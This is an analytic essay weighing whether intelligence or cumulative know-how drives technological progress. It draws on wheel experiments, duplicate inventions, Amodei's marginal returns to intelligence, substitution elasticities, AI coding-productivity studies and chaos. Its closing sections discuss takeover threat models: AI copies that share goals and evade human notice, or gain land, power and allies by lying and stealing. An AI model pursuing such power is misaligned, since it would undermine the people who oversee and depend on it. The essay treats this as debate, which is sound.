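In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it any better. They used a wheel that rolls down a sloping rail, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, the wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher. These two effects can conflict, because moving the top weight outwards raises the centre of mass but also takes that weight further from the axle.

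The researchers arranged people in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast they went. Everyone also took a test of understanding, in which they predicted which wheel would go faster in each of ten pairs. In five pairs, the wheels differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and in the other five, in their centre of mass.

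The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end did not understand them noticeably better than people at the start. In another version, each person also passed a written theory to the next, but this did not noticeably speed up improvement. Most of the theories were simple and concerned only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory explored fewer arrangements.

So people can sometimes improve a device without understanding it better. But the wheel is easy to improve by trial and error, because it has only four weights, each attempt produces an exact speed, and a bad arrangement does no harm. A participant also needs enough sense to keep the faster arrangement. Derex and colleagues claim only that understanding isn't necessary. Understanding might still save a lot of time, since an engineer who understood both factors could probably have found a very good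 arrangement on her first attempt.

Understanding matters more when people can't risk many failures. NASA's engineers had to work out the route to the Moon in advance, because they couldn't launch thousands of crews at random and copy the ones that came back. They used mechanics that others had developed since Newton, so the Moon landing needed both reasoning and a lot of inherited know-how.

François Osiurak and colleagues reject the idea that understanding plays only a small part. In 2021 they published a partial replication of the wheel experiment in which people's understanding did improve as their wheels got faster. That would undermine the main finding of Derex and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether people built better wheels because they understood more, or understood more because they had better wheels to study.

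An earlier experiment by Osiurak's group, from 2016, bears more directly on whether intelligence matters. People learned from others how to make an object, then passed on the method. The learners' physical reasoning predicted their success better than their social skills did, even when a teacher could explain the method. This suggests that a good learner usually works out at least part of what a teacher is doing. But the researchers measured these abilities and did not change them, so a trait that goes with good physical reasoning, such as patience, could explain part of the result.

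### Two telephones on the same day

If inventions depend mainly on shared know-how, then other people with the same know-how should often reach the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on a telephone with the US Patent Office on the same day. Henrich and Muthukrishna think such cases show that the ideas in circulation matter more than any single genius.

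A long list of duplicate inventions suggests that many inventors were replaceable, but it doesn't prove that inventions are inevitable. Suppose many people work independently on each of many problems, and each person has a small chance of success. If an average of m people per problem would succeed within ten years, the chance that exactly k people succeed on a given problem in that time is about mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!.

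| Average number of successes (m) | Nobody succeeds | Exactly one person succeeds | Two or more succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If the average is 1, about a quarter of the problems will have two or more solvers, enough to fill a long list, but more than a third will have none. Ogburn and Thomas counted only the duplicates, so we can't tell from their list which row of the table is closest to the truth. We would also need to know how many inventions had a single inventor, and how many possible inventions nobody made.

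Even if the average is high, we can conclude only that the world didn't need Bell in particular. It may still have needed people with his abilities, just as a village with ten wells can lose any one of them but not all ten. If everyone working on these problems were a little better at solving them, the average would rise and inventions would tend to come sooner.

Critics, including the economist Jacob Schmookler, have also objected that many supposed duplicates are different inventions under one name. In 1839, for example, Louis Daguerre and William Henry Fox Talbot both announced ways to make photographs. Daguerre's method produced a single picture on a silvered plate, while Talbot's produced a paper negative from which he could print copies. Without Talbot, the world would still have had photographs that year, but it might have waited longer for a good way to copy them.

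Some inventions seem to have been much less likely. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that the wheel was apparently invented only once, in Eurasia. That may not be quite right, because people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals. But they don't seem to have built carts, perhaps because they had no oxen or horses to pull them.

### What had changed when change sped up

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not result from a rise in innate intelligence. He concludes that our greater intelligence is a poor explanation of our greater power.

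Evidence about skulls supports his case. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, our ancestors' skulls probably stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, and our brains may have shrunk during the last 20,000 years. If innate intelligence stayed roughly constant, a change in it can't explain why life later changed so much faster.

But Chapman underestimates early humans. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and nearly the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. They probably also drove many large animals to extinction along the way. Chimpanzees have never done anything similar. The gap between large brains and these journeys is still long, but it is much shorter than the one Chapman describes.

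Skull size is also a crude guide to what a brain can do. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human brain didn't reach its present rounded shape until between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the change in shape made people better at reasoning, so we can't assume that the brain stopped changing in important ways once it reached full size.

A sudden acceleration doesn't require a new cause, either. Suppose know-how grows by 0.1% per generation because people of constant intelligence keep making small improvements. After 8,000 generations, or about 200,000 years, they will have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with. About 98% of the increase will have come in the second half of that time, and about 63% in the last 25,000 years. People will have been improving things at the same rate all along, but someone who looked only at the end might think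 a new force had appeared. Real history was less smooth, since people sometimes lost know-how, as the Polar Inuit did.

Both sides accept that copying takes mental ability. Boyd and colleagues say that sophisticated, flexible thinking matters too, and people who copy selectively have to judge who is worth copying. Pinker cites evidence that men in hunter-gatherer societies don't produce as much food as they eat until about 18, and that their output peaks at 32. He takes this as a sign that hunting depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire, as Boyd and colleagues would also expect. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that our unusual mental abilities evolved because natural selection favoured people who could pass on know-how efficiently. If so, human intelligence and know-how each helped to produce the other.

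The two sides still disagree about which factor to credit, partly because they make different comparisons. Yudkowsky compares humans with other animals, which differ greatly in mental ability. Chapman compares modern people with their distant ancestors, where the difference in know-how is much more obvious than any difference in innate ability. In the same way, we blame a dropped match for a fire in a hayloft, where there is always oxygen, but we would blame a leak for a fire in a laboratory that keeps oxygen out.

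Even the second comparison isn't simple, because know-how also changes what people can work out. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". A child who has learned fractions can solve problems that the cleverest adult in such a society could not. Intelligence in the sense of what a brain could do before anyone taught it probably changed little in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but what an educated person could work out may have increased a good deal, along with trade, printing and the number of people sharing ideas. We can see what happened to the Polar Inuit when know-how disappeared and then returned, but historians have no similar case for the Industrial Revolution in which education stayed the same while everything else changed.

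## How much more change more intelligence would bring

Even if the farmer's intelligence helped turn the valley green, ten times as much intelligence might not have made it much greener, because she had only one stream.

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) says we should ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that develops AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He calls this benefit the marginal return to intelligence, a term adapted from economics, where the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output from a little more of it when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains very little from an eleventh pilot. By "intelligence" Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, and he leaves open whether it is one ability or several.

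The planes are a complementary input, something else that the pilots need before they can have any effect. Amodei lists five factors that intelligence either needs or can't get past:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and an experiment that builds on another has to wait for its result.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Cleverer physicists might not do much better until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
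- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Constraints from humans. New drugs need clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can unstir a pudding.

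Amodei rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but less so over time, because intelligent people find ways around them. For example, biologists might learn to do in a dish what they now do in live animals. Physical laws are the only factor people can't get around.

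Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He gives three reasons. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill. The projects are often small and neglected, so money can't be the main factor. And some discoveries came years later than they could have. He says biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

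The history of CRISPR supports him less than he suggests. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they protect bacteria until 2007, and the editing tool followed about five years later. Much of the delay was therefore spent waiting for evidence. Scientists who make several major discoveries are also ambiguous evidence, since one famous discovery makes it easier to get money, equipment and good students for the next. Even so, several of the steps in CRISPR's development only required someone to make a connection that others had missed, and more good minds would presumably have made some of those connections sooner.

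### What a thousandfold increase buys

How much the other factors limit intelligence depends on how easily intelligence can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. The higher σ is, the more easily people can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. It is low for pilots and planes, for example, because extra pilots can't make up for missing planes.

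Suppose that output Y depends equally on intelligence A and one complementary input K:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes Y = √(A × K). One unit of each input gives one unit of output, and from there only the intelligence increases.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with 1,000 times | Output with unlimited intelligence |
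|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

At an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by about 32. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project that takes ten weeks, five of thinking and five of waiting for cells to grow. A team that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in under an hour but still has to wait five weeks for the cells, so it completes almost twice as many projects a year.

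The result also depends on the equal weights. If the thinking took nine of the ten weeks, the same team could complete nearly ten times as many projects. The waiting time could also change. If someone also found a way to grow the cells ten times as fast, the original project would go from almost twice as fast to almost 20 times as fast. So two people can accept the same formula and still disagree enormously about the future, because only one of them expects K to stay fixed.

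Nobody knows the elasticity for intelligence in general. In principle, we could use spending to find out whether it is above or below 1. As intelligence gets cheaper, its share of spending should fall if the elasticity is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. But nobody sells intelligence by the unit, and wages also pay for strength, patience and punctuality. The mathematicians from poorer countries produced less than equally talented contestants from rich ones, which is evidence that talent needs other inputs. But we can't tell from this to what extent much more talent could have replaced those inputs.

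### More code than anyone ships

The best recent figure comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, working paper, May 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that finish a line of code as the programmer types it raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to a program, by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with developers brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

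The gains were smaller at the stages closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues found 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap from the same research, with 741% more lines of code from the latest tools but 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. A program has to pass through several stages before anyone can use it, and the slowest stage determines the overall pace. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which in the example above limits the total gain to 26%, however good the AI becomes. The equal weights in the example aren't theirs, so the closeness of 26% to the 30% rise in releases may be a coincidence.

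Developers might adopt a new tool just as they are about to start a large project, in which case their commits would have risen anyway. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three, in which companies gave a random selection of their developers an AI assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. So these tools do seem to help people get more done. But the companies counted tasks, not releases, so the experiments can't confirm that the gains shrink before release.

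The figure of 0.25 is also easy to overinterpret. The input that AI couldn't replace was human effort, and much of the human effort in software goes into reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build, all of which take intelligence. So the bottleneck may partly have been a shortage of the kinds of intelligence that the tools lacked. If so, a system that also reviewed code well could increase releases considerably without extra data or time. If "intelligence" covers several abilities, we should expect this sort of bottleneck when only one of them improves.

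The flat usage looks more like the result of an outside limit, because better programming doesn't give customers more hours in the day. But people who spend an hour a day on apps may now be using better ones, and total usage doesn't measure that improvement. Some of the new projects may also reach users later.

### Every possible valley

Some limits on intelligence follow from mathematics alone. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for search. The basic result is that all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average over every possible problem of a given size, with each problem counted equally.

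To see why, suppose a stream has three bends, each either good or bad for digging, and the eight possible streams are equally likely. A farmer chooses where to dig by careful reasoning, and her rival chooses by rolling a die. Both have a one in two chance of success at the first bend they try. If that bend is bad, four possible streams remain, and whichever bend they try next is good in two of them. So the farmer learns nothing about the other bends from her failure, and she does no better than her rival.

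The theorem would rule out a general intelligence, or mean that more intelligence couldn't help overall, only if our world were like a random pick from all possible worlds. If we describe a hillside by its height at 100 points in a row, with ten possible heights at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible hillsides. Fewer than 1 in 10⁵¹ of them are smooth enough that neighbouring points never differ by more than one level, so smooth hillsides have almost no effect on the average. But most real hillsides are fairly smooth, so looking at the slope helps the farmer. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, so the theorem doesn't make all agents equal on that measure either.

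The theorem rules out a method that beats the others at everything without assuming anything about the problem. An agent that does very well in one kind of world must do worse than chance in some others. But the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have already found all the regularities in our world.

### Twenty more days of weather

A chaotic system has many regularities, but they are of limited use to a forecaster because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches a certain size. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days. Making our measurements a thousand times more accurate is equivalent to halving the error about ten times (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so it adds about 20 days. Making them a million times more accurate adds about 40.

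In real weather, each improvement in measurement probably extends the forecast by less than the one before, because errors about small things, such as single thunderstorms, grow within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Amodei makes a similar point about computing power, and concludes that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a typical chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.

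We can often change things we can't predict, though. The farmer doesn't know whether it will rain on a particular day next spring, but she knows that summers are drier than winters, and she can dig an overflow so that her channel survives a storm. Engineers can even steady some chaotic systems with small, well-timed pushes, because small pushes have large effects in such systems. Chaos is a much bigger problem for plans that depend on a long series of exact predictions, such as a scheme to bring down a government by guessing months ahead what each minister will do.

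Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of possible performance in some fields. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks.

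In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project accepts that some errors are unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In the 1980s, people might have thought that professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified ordinary people who did better, and others found that combining many forecasts did better still. AI Futures Project compares believing in a human limit to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and deciding that this must be the speed of light.

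This is a good argument against putting the ceiling exactly at human level. It doesn't establish how much room is left above that, and AI Futures Project grants that there may not be much in forecasting. Persuasion is harder to assess because people in tests rarely have to give up anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a test in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, but point out that people often give to charity anyway. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore count against a general belief that human ability is the ceiling, but not strictly against their prediction.

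### Power on loan

Persuasion matters in this dispute because people do most large things through other people. Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by that definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it doesn't seem to have much to do with extreme power, since physicists don't run the world.

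Patel's example refutes the loose definition but not a more careful one. A president who loses an election loses most of her power overnight, though she can solve problems as well as before. Legg and Hutter avoid this difficulty by comparing agents in the same environments. To compare Stalin with a physicist this way, we would have to ask what each would have achieved from the same starting position. The example does show how easily we can mistake a person's position for their ability.

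He also argues that games such as Go give us a misleading idea of where political power comes from, because the players start out almost equal and only strategy counts. This argument doesn't depend on definitions. A president gets most of his power from a government that hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this granted power, which other people lend you, as opposed to inherent power, which is part of you.

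A reader of Patel's essay replied that someone with an IQ of 70 probably couldn't become president. Perhaps nearly all serious candidates for high office are fairly clever, and charisma and ambition decide which of them wins. Intelligence can be necessary for power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and are more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. This resembles the argument from cumulative culture. They apply it to AI by separating two steps: from more capable systems to more powerful ones, and from more powerful systems to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing, but want to prevent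 the first step by limiting what people allow AI systems to do.

In a later guide from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design. For example, a program that makes itself ten times cleverer overnight still lacks the bank's permission to move money. They also expect economic effects to be gradual. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change how people worked, because people had to invent uses for them and reorganise around them.

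AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official tool, but in one study it cites, 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. AI Futures Project adds that companies with a superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock this kind of hope in *AI as Social Technology*. They say some writers treat advanced AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve the "dross and cruft of human institutions".

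The mockery is deserved when someone says superintelligence will remove an obstacle but not how, which is the fault XiXiDu's "magic" test was meant to expose. But lobbyists do change regulations, and some are much better at it than others, so it is sensible to think a cleverer lobbyist would change more of them. The doctors are a difficulty for the other side, because if they consult a chatbot without asking the hospital, the hospital's caution doesn't slow them down. We would still need to know whether their patients do any better, and the programmers who wrote so much more code than they released are a reason not to assume it.

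### A thousand copies

Patel's critics have a better reply than the one about IQ. One reader pointed out that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large group is, and that an AI can become a group by copying itself and passing its memories to the copies. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay added that people with different talents have to come together before they can do anything large, and power goes to whoever can direct them, but thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals wouldn't need such a leader. If one system combined a physicist's understanding of matter with a politician's understanding of people, the commenter argued, its copies might pursue their goals in ways that humans would struggle to prevent or even notice.

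This answers part of Patel's argument. Much of the authority and trust in a human organisation exists to get people with different interests to cooperate, and copies that share a goal would need less of both. It is uncertain whether they would share a goal, since copies with different tasks and information could come to want different things.

Copies are less useful for improving judgement. If a thousand people estimate the height of a hill and their errors are independent, the error in their average is typically about 3% as large as one person's error. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is still about 71% as large, and adding more people hardly helps. Copies of one system would tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them could all agree on the same wrong answer.

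They would also need land, electricity and factories that belong to other people, and permission to use them. Cooperation among the copies doesn't provide any of these, but the copies could try to get them as people do, by selling their work, hiring staff, making allies, or lying and stealing. People have built great fortunes and political movements from almost nothing, so intelligence can help someone acquire what they lack. It usually takes years, though, and most people who try fail, partly because everyone else is competing for the same things and can refuse to deal with them.

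In the production example, an elasticity of 0.5 limited a thousandfold increase in intelligence to a doubling of output. If the copies also acquired ten times as much of the other input, output would rise nearly 20-fold, and with a thousand times as much, it would rise a thousandfold. At that elasticity, making the copies even more intelligent would add almost nothing unless it helped them get more of the other input.

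Amodei thinks AI systems will probably help to build better ones, but he expects other factors to limit this too, so its effects will be smaller than people imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can rule out ways to speed up or get round most of his bottlenecks. Amodei mostly agrees, because he expects intelligence to find ways round them over time. The two differ mainly about how long that would take.

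Patel agrees that AI could become powerful, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary ways, rather than one AI to outthink everybody. These firms could consist of the copies his critics describe. They would still have to win customers, sign contracts and wait for deliveries, and somebody could turn them down at each step.
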